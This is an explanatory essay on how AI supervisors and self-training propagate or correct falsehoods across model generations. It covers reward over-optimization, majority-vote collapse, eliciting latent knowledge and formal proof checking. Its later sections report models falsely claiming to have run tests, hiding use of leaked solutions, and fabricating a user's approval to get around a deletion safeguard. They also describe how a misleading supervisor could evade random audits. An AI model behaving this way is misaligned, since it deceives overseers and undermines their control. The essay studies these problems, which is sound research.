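The size of the gap depends on the task. A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, because checking only requires looking at each row, column and box, while solving requires a search. On small sudoku puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B was right 9% of the time, and filtering its own answers added 17 percentage points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, because they could not check the puzzles reliably either. On trivia questions, the 72B model was right 41% of the time, but the gap was below one point for every model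 size.

Song and colleagues explain the trivia result by noting that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little. A wrong date, for example, contains no sign that it is wrong. This makes inherited falsehoods hard to correct, since a model that has learned that old window glass flows will usually also accept that claim when it checks an answer. Newer models that reason before judging may do better on puzzles, but reasoning helps less with facts they never learned.

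When one model judged another's answers, more capable judges were better at telling correct answers from mistakes, but more capable writers made mistakes that were harder to detect. An older model supervising a more capable successor is therefore at a disadvantage.

The gap also shrinks as models filter and retrain on their own answers. When Song and colleagues had models with 7 to 72 billion parameters do this on school mathematics problems, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers was correct went down. The researchers suspect that the models could not recognize rare correct answers and so filtered them out.

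### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The judge accepts all 70 correct answers and 3 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 27.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 73 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong answers the judge can catch | 27 | 0 |
| Error rate | 30% | 4.1% |
| Share of answers with an error the judge can't catch | 3% | 4.1% |

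The gap is almost 26 percentage points, so a successor that trains on the 73 answers should be much more accurate. But the same judge, unchanged, missed 10% of the wrong answers in the original set and misses all of those in the filtered set, so a developer who uses it to measure progress will find an error rate of zero. A second judge that also missed 10% of errors, but independently of the first, would catch 2.7 of the 3 remaining errors on average.

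Real judges also reject some correct answers, which can make a falsehood much more common. Suppose a model answers the question about old window panes ten times, giving the correct explanation seven times and saying that the glass flowed three times. A judge that marks the flowing-glass explanation as correct will reject the seven correct answers and accept the other three. On this question, the successor then trains only on the false explanation, even if filtering improved the training data overall.

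### Searching harder finds the judge's mistakes

Filtering chooses among answers the model already gives fairly often. Reinforcement learning can also make rare answers common if they score well. Suppose a reward model scores nearly every answer at its true quality, which ranges evenly from 0 to 1. One answer in 1,000 is a persuasive falsehood that has a true quality of 0 but scores 2. Developers sample n answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

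| Answers sampled (n) | Average score | Average true quality | Chance that the chosen answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 63% |

As we search harder for answers that a reward model rates highly, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls. A light search mostly finds better answers, but a heavy one mostly finds the reward model's rare mistakes, even though an audit of randomly chosen answers would have found the model 99.9% accurate.

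Researchers call this reward-model over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the experiment that became the standard way to study it. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then trained a language model to maximize the score from a smaller reward model. That score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then often fell. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

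Developers could respond by retraining the judge on the successor's latest output, so that it learns to reject the errors it has been rewarding. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained. Starting each round from the original language model was most robust, but it limited how far training could go.

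Judges can therefore partly keep up with optimization, at least when they are retrained on reliable labels. In the simulations, the gold model provided these labels, since its scores counted as the truth by definition. An AI supervisor can't provide reliable labels for claims it misjudges, so a judge retrained on its labels will relearn the supervisor's blind spots. Developers can also train a specialized judge, as DeepSeek did with the proof verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, but that judge needs reliable labels too. AI-written safety research would face the same optimization pressure if models graded it.

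### Training on a majority vote

A model can also serve as its own judge by voting. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times, and its most common answer, called the pseudo-label, is treated as correct. Answers that match the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The method needs no answer key. It relies on models' tendency to answer more consistently when they are right.

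*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this process drives a model toward whichever answer it gave most often at the start, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update makes it more likely. Each round of training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model.

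Suppose a model gives the flowing-glass story 55% of the time and the correct explanation 45% of the time, and β is 1. The story wins the vote each round, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. Its probability rises to 77% after one round, 90% after two and 99.5% after five, even though the model receives no new evidence about glass.

This outcome depends on the details of training. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, shows that extra rounds make no difference if the penalty always refers to the original model. In the glass example, the false story would then stay at 77%, and the correct explanation would become less common but not disappear. Chance also affects the first few votes. With 16 samples, the correct explanation would win the first vote about 26% of the time and tie about 18% of the time, so training could also settle on the truth.

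Such reversals seem to be uncommon. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

### One answer for every question

Majority-vote training can work very well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per problem. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy roughly matched the best result from training on correct answers.

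On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the model's reward jumped. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving one answer to everything earns the full reward because the model's answers then always match each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse. Majority voting helped Qwen2.5-3B on science problems for a while, but performance collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged on a single output, which maximized agreement. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with majority voting.

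The theorem about majority votes treats each question separately and has the model settle on that question's own most common answer, so it doesn't predict the collapse to a single answer for every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes the collapse to the model using the same weights for every problem. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others, where it may then win more votes. The paper's remedy is to exclude the final answer from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

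Other remedies avoid taking the pseudo-label from the model's current answers to the same question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question, or the majority answer of a teacher that changes more slowly than the student. Both kept training stable and scored better on average than earlier methods that also train without answer keys. They make it harder to earn rewards with one stock answer, but they offer little protection against a misconception, because it survives rephrasing and a slower-changing copy of the model would share it.

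Shafayat and colleagues point out that early stopping helps here too, if developers have a small set of problems with known answers. Better settings alone may only delay the collapse. In a study by He and colleagues that tuned five methods that reward agreement or confidence, nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

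Another option is to withhold the reward when nobody can confirm the majority answer. In *JURY-RL* (2026), an answer is chosen by majority vote, and a formal proof check determines whether it is rewarded. The paper compares several ways to handle answers that the check could not confirm. On average, giving no reward scored 1.3 percentage points below the best method, while rewarding the majority answer anyway scored 6.1 points below it, which was worse than majority voting without any proof check.

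### Harder questions and worse labels

Models can also write the questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its majority answer, so the reward is highest when half of them match. The Solver then trains on its own majority answers to problems where 3 to 7 of its 10 attempts agreed.

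The researchers had GPT-4o answer 200 of the Challenger's problems from each of three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The Solver's pseudo-labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Qwen3-4B, the average score on standard mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over those rounds, then fell to 46.5 in a fourth. Scores for smaller models peaked earlier.

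The share of false claims in the training data therefore grew with each round, as it would if falsehoods were compounding, but the Solver improved slightly when tested on the same problems. On the first round's problems, the first-round Solver was right 59% of the time and the third-round Solver 61%. On the third round's problems, the figures were 47% and 50.5%. The labels got worse because the problems became harder faster than the Solver improved. The Challenger also earned its reward by finding problems that split the vote, where a majority is least reliable. GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on the harder problems too, so the true decline could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

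*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which a model's pseudo-labels for hard problems became steadily more accurate over three rounds, even though the problems selected for training became harder. The data consisted of 2,000 easier problems with correct answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trained on the easy problems, then labeled the hard ones. When two of its attempts at a problem agreed, it trained on the shared answer. When they differed, it reconsidered and either settled on an answer or left the problem for a later round.

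Both experiments moved toward harder problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the different results. Yu and colleagues kept the correct answers to the easy problems in the training data in every round, and their model could put off problems it was unsure about. R-Zero had no correct answers and deliberately looked for problems its model was unsure about. When Yu and colleagues removed the step that sorts problems by uncertainty, scores dropped by 4.6 points on average, more than when they removed any other part of the method. However, a model that confidently believes a falsehood gives the same answer twice, so this step would accept the falsehood as a reliable label.

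### When wrong votes still teach

Majority voting sometimes corrects answers on problems outside the training set, which is hard to explain if it only reinforces what the model already believes. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the answers that earned the highest reward were mostly wrong. The model nevertheless began to give correct answers to two other problems it had been getting wrong.

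*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each problem in a batch pushes the model's weights slightly in some direction, and training adds these pushes together. In a typical batch, a problem's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so the effect of wrong labels depends on whether their pushes add up. When 51 of the 256 labels in a batch are wrong, their combined push is 51 times as long as a single one if they all point the same way, but only about seven times as long (√51 ≈ 7) if they point in unrelated directions.

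The researchers tested this by marking some correct answers as wrong and some wrong answers as correct. They chose these answers either at random or by length, taking the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the update from correct marks. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

| Share of marks reversed | At random | By the length rule |
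|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 come from estimation error.) Random mistakes weakened the push toward the truth but did not redirect it. At 30%, mistakes that followed the rule made the model worse. Larger batches would not have helped, because mistakes that push in the same direction add up as fast as the correct signal.

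On mathematics problems, the mistakes in majority votes behaved like random ones. Training on majority votes and training on correct answers produced updates in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models tested. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps of majority-vote training. That is about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed.

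The shorter training run helps reconcile this result with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on 256 problems each, or 5,120 problems in total, while the collapse came after a peak at 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Even in the shorter run, correct answers worked better than votes, raising majority-answer accuracy on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. The mistakes from different steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than random ones would.

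Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Meta's Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. In mathematics, Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the correct ones. It learned more from noisy labels after further pretraining on mathematics and training on worked solutions.

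Falsehoods about the world are less likely to cancel out than slips in arithmetic. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions because those errors are shared across questions. Practice also helps less with facts. Working on one algebra problem can improve the reasoning a model uses on the next, but it won't teach the model how glassmakers made window panes.

### Errors in a model's own words

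Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

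If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models corrected the same errors when users made them.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, since ordinary example answers seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples with many such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the models. Reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for today's leading models, most of which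 reason in this way.

These results suggest giving a model's output to a separate copy as if someone else had written it. But Tsui inserted most of the errors, and many were far more obvious than the ones models make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

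Even a correction rate that low can matter over many generations. If a separate copy raised no false alarms and caught 4.3% of the undetectable errors from the earlier example in each generation, those errors would level off at about 10% of claims. If it caught 10.8%, they would level off at about 4%. To catch most of the rest, a reviewer would need knowledge the writer lacks or a way to test the claims.

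## Knowing that a claim is false and saying so

A reviewer that knows more than the writer may still mark a claim it has learned is false as correct if training rewarded it for agreeing with false labels. To correct inherited errors, a reviewer must therefore both recognize false claims and report them.

A model can represent one thing and assert another. It represents a fact if its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, contain the fact in a usable form. Its assertions also depend on which ones training rewarded.

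Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a likely example of a model asserting something that it represented as false. An early snapshot of the model wrote two strategies for a browser game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no way to run code. Researchers used a tool that translates activations into English, and its output at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". Such translations can be wrong, so this evidence is only suggestive.

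### The two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of training a model to say what it represents. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the system could hardly have predicted it without representing the trick.

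Developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the system's internal state. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts into words what the system represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can see what happened, but when the thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

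Likewise, a successor trained on a supervising model's labels could become a truthful reporter or an imitator of its supervisor.

### When 1% of the labels are wrong

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 statements and gets 100 of them wrong. The table shows how many labels each kind of reporter would match.

| | No errors | Errors follow a rule | Errors at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 100% | 99% | 99% |
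| Imitator | 100% | 100% | 99% |

If the supervisor mislabels exactly the statements about glass flowing, the imitator can predict every error, so training favors the imitator. If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict them, so the imitator loses its advantage.

A difference of 1% may seem too small to matter, but it adds up over many labels. Suppose training chose the reporter with the shortest total description, counting both the reporter and the information needed to reconstruct the labels from its answers. For a truthful reporter, the 1% of predictable errors costs

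−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

per label, or about 808 bits for all 10,000. The imitator pays nothing, so the truthful reporter wins only if it is more than 808 bits simpler. With a million labels it would have to be about 81,000 bits simpler. Real training favors simplicity only loosely, but the calculation shows why collecting more labels from the same supervisor can make matters worse.

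Christiano and colleagues also note that any systematic error could favor the imitator, but they are fairly optimistic about reducing such errors and think a rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. Developers could penalize an answer only when the labeler is confident that it is wrong, have an AI critic point out how the labeler might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. These remedies work less well if the labeler and the critic are models that share a misconception.

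Even perfect labels don't solve the problem, because both reporters match all of them. Training produces whichever reporter is easier to learn.

### Whether the truth is easier to report

Truthful reporting is plausibly easier than imitating a supervisor, because an imitator has to model the supervisor, misconceptions included, while a truthful reporter only has to find what the AI already represents. A penalty on complexity might therefore favor truthful reporting.

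Christiano and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model represents the world. How hard it is to imitate a supervisor depends on the supervisor, but translating gets harder as the model's representations become more detailed and less like human concepts. If a model represented a room atom by atom, a truthful reporter would need a complicated function just to count the people in it.

Truthful reporting might also take less computation, because the model has already worked out what happened, whereas an imitator must also work out what the supervisor would conclude. The researchers consider this more promising. It could still fail if the training questions are so easy that simulating the supervisor takes little computation.

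Developers could also add questions that the usual supervisor would get wrong but someone else can answer. In the vault example, the person who tampered with the camera could label the footage. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would fail these questions, but one that imitates a better-informed viewer would pass them and still mislead people about tricks that nobody understands. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could earn this reward without being truthful by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage.

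Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that imitation is the usual result. Experimental results are mixed. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong tests, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but students copied almost everything when the teacher's answer appeared in the question.

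### Popular misconceptions

Early language models often repeated common misconceptions. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, probably because they were better at predicting what people write, including misconceptions. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, which made GPT-3 look worse, but they saw the same trend in other model families.

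That trend is now mostly of historical interest, because developers train widely used assistants further after pretraining. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after further training on human feedback. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on human or AI feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. GPT-4's improvement suggests that it had already learned many of the correct answers and that feedback made it more likely to give them, though feedback corrects a myth only if the labelers recognize that it is false.

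### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even when every document is accurate. Nobody can infer a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has hardly seen the date can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The introduction rate n is therefore above zero even when a model inherits no errors from a supervisor or from false text.

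A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the way developers grade models, since most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two candidate successors each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Candidate A admits when it doesn't know, and candidate B always guesses.

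| | Correct | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Candidate B | 760 | 240 | 760 | 520 |

Developers who don't penalize wrong answers will choose candidate B. If B then answers the same questions to produce training data for the next model, 240 of its 1,000 answers will be false.

If a wrong answer loses x points, a guess that has probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)x on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when p is above x/(1 + x), which is 50% for a one-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

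Some tests already subtract points for wrong answers. On one, AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5.1 got a net score of 0.57, about the same as its predecessor Mythos 5. It attempted more questions and got more right, but also more wrong. Such scoring discourages a model from guessing when it is unsure, for example about the date of a church window, but not from repeating a falsehood it is confident about, such as the claim that old window glass flows.

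### Facts implanted by training

Two 2025 studies tested whether models reject falsehoods that researchers deliberately trained into them. The method resembles ordinary training on synthetic text. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a model write about 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents that took a false claim for granted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on these documents, came to accept all but the most implausible claims.

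In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly such beliefs hold. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 false documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were subtly false, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were plainly false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

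Most of the implanted beliefs survived scrutiny. Telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles weakened them only slightly. In a four-turn debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions, models usually kept their beliefs and often argued back. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference in another model, Qwen3-32B. After being trained to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F, that model acknowledged the common advice to use 350°F and still chose 450°F.

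Plainly false claims were less stable. Llama used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. A model like this would be a poor grader because it could mark correct physics answers wrong, even though it would reject the false law if asked about it directly.

The form of the question also affects whether a model chooses the true option. Wang and colleagues found that models generally chose the false option when they only had to pick an answer, but did better when they saw full descriptions of both versions and had to reason about which was more likely. A bare preference label is closer to the first case. Asking a supervisor to explain and compare the two accounts before choosing might therefore catch more errors, though it would help least with plausible falsehoods.

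Looking inside the models gave a similar result. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Falsehoods that didn't contradict much of what the model had already learned were the hardest to detect, and an inherited falsehood could easily be like this.

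More capable models did not resist better either. Wang and colleagues found about the same degree of belief in three successively more capable Claude models, and Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked better on larger models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's may differ. About half of the training documents in these experiments supported a single false claim, which is an unusually large share. An ordinary successor would be trained on far fewer such documents and more that contradict them, so its belief in an inherited falsehood would probably be weaker.

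Models give up false beliefs more easily when those beliefs come only from the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts the prompt supplied. These models believed the supplied facts more than an ordinary model did, but abandoned them under pressure more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about a single false fact.

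### False reports of finished work

Models also make false claims about their own work, such as reporting that they ran a test when they did not. Developers and other models may use these reports to decide what to train on.

Anthropic used a classifier to screen training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. In environments that several models shared, the rate fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 (September). The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Even at 0.18%, a million episodes would include 1,800 false reports.

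The rates are higher when models have to report that something failed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which models summarized coding sessions that had gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so 4.6% of the time.

Other kinds of honesty have not improved at the same rate. MASK tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, and Mythos 5.1 was less honest on it than other recent Claude models. When instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, while noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but "low-harm". On coding tasks where the solution had been left in the files, it used the solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. A developer who looked only at the finished code would count these cases as ordinary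 successes.

Once, during internal use, a system required a user's approval before deleting data, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and no long-running strategic deception.

### Mistaken and misleading supervisors

The supervisors discussed so far have mostly been mistaken or careless. One that knowingly misleads could choose which labels to falsify, perhaps to give its successor a preference that developers would remove if they noticed it.

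Suppose two supervisors each produce 100,000 labels, and human auditors check a random 500 from each. One supervisor gets 1,000 labels wrong by mistake and doesn't try to hide the errors. The other misleads deliberately, and might falsify only the few labels that matter most to it, or choose claims that the auditors can seldom judge correctly.

| Supervisor | False labels | Share the auditors would recognize | Chance of finding at least one |
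|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 1,000 | All | 99% |
| Misleading, hard-to-judge claims | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 39% |
| Misleading, few claims | 20 | All | 10% |
| Misleading, few hard-to-judge claims | 20 | 1 in 10 | 1% |

Checking more labels helps, but it soon takes a lot of work. The auditors need to check about 300 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 obvious errors, and about 14,000 for the same chance of finding at least one of the 20 obvious falsehoods.

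Auditors can also learn more from an error if the supervisor is mistaken than if it is deliberately misleading. If they find the myth that glass is a slow-flowing liquid in a mistaken supervisor's labels, they can search for related claims and will probably find more. A misleading supervisor could scatter its falsehoods across unrelated subjects so that each looks like an isolated mistake. The estimated error rate is also a poor measure of the harm, because 20 well-chosen false labels may do more damage than 1,000 careless ones.

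One advantage of random checks against a misleading supervisor is that it can't know which labels auditors will check, provided they draw the sample after it has finished. This advantage disappears if they test the supervisor on separate questions that it can recognize as a test. Such recognition is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts, internal readings linked one of the model's choices to its treating the situation as a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this makes the model behave better or worse. The figure is therefore not evidence of deception, but it does mean that good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

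Anthropic has also tested whether models can misbehave rarely enough to escape notice. It instructed them to take a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled each setting 4,000 times. Mythos 5.1 took the action less than 1% of the time when the prompt supplied a source of randomness, and never when it had to find its own. A supervisor wouldn't need randomness, however, because it could falsify only the labels on one uncommon subject. If that subject made up one label in 10,000, a random sample of 4,000 labels would miss it about 67% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

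Tools that read activations may catch a misleading supervisor more easily than a mistaken one, because a misleading supervisor represents the truth while asserting something else. Such tools appear to have detected this conflict in the case of the invented game results. If the supervisor has learned the glass myth as fact, there is no such conflict to detect.

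## Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion

Grounding means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on any model's opinion. If every model in a sequence has learned as fact that old window glass flows, a laboratory measurement of glass would expose the error, but the models' answers and activations would not.

Some checks are more grounded than others, because models can influence a check by writing the tests, choosing what to measure or advising the experts. The table ranks five checks, starting with the one whose result depends least on models.

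| Check | Falsehoods it catches | Falsehoods it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Program execution | Code that gives wrong results on the inputs tried | Bugs on other inputs, and wrong expected results |
| Measured outcome | Predictions that fail | False explanations that predict the same outcome |
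| Expert judgment | Claims that conflict with what experts know | Errors that experts share or overlook |
| Unrelated model | Errors that this model doesn't share | Misconceptions in both models' training data |

An unrelated model barely counts as grounding, since its verdict is still a model's opinion. The table includes it for comparison. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that it belongs at the bottom.

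### Measurements and experts

Measurement can take a long time to expose an error. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to events that happen only 70% of the time. The gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 84 forecasts have resolved.

A measurement can also seem to support a false explanation. If someone measured old window panes and found most of them thicker at the bottom, the result would fit equally well whether the glass had flowed or glaziers had usually set the thicker edge at the bottom. Only a different measurement, such as how fast glass flows, can distinguish the two explanations, and someone has to think of making it.

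Experts can judge many claims that nobody can measure or prove, but they also miss errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check competition proofs that people had already graded, then reviewed cases where a model had rejected a proof that the graders accepted. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error that the graders missed in 8 of 10 cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, had done so in only 1 of 20, and 18 of its complaints were unfounded. A strong model can therefore help correct expert labels by pointing to a specific step for a person to check.

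### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Formal proofs used to take too much work for routine use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

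On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

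People could check the proof because nearly all the work was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Models helped run some of these checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check a proof that Claude had helped find. The checking programs determined whether the proof passed, and other people could repeat the runs, so Claude's involvement doesn't undermine the result. In Rubinstein's check, all 175,187 files compiled, and a separately written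 checker accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the main theorems.

#### Bugs in the checkers

A bug in a proof checker could let a false proof through, and a model under pressure to produce proofs might find it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Breitner had not seen any model exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to.

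Running several checkers guards against this only if they don't share a bug. Breitner therefore wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics already does. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

#### What people still had to read

No program could check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines for this statement, four related statements and the list of axioms. Those lines also depend on Mathlib definitions, which people had vetted before the proof existed.

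David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis left out the condition that s is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Lean did not flag the omission; two other mathematicians pointed it out. Loeffler and Michael Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that if the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been "trivially false". The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

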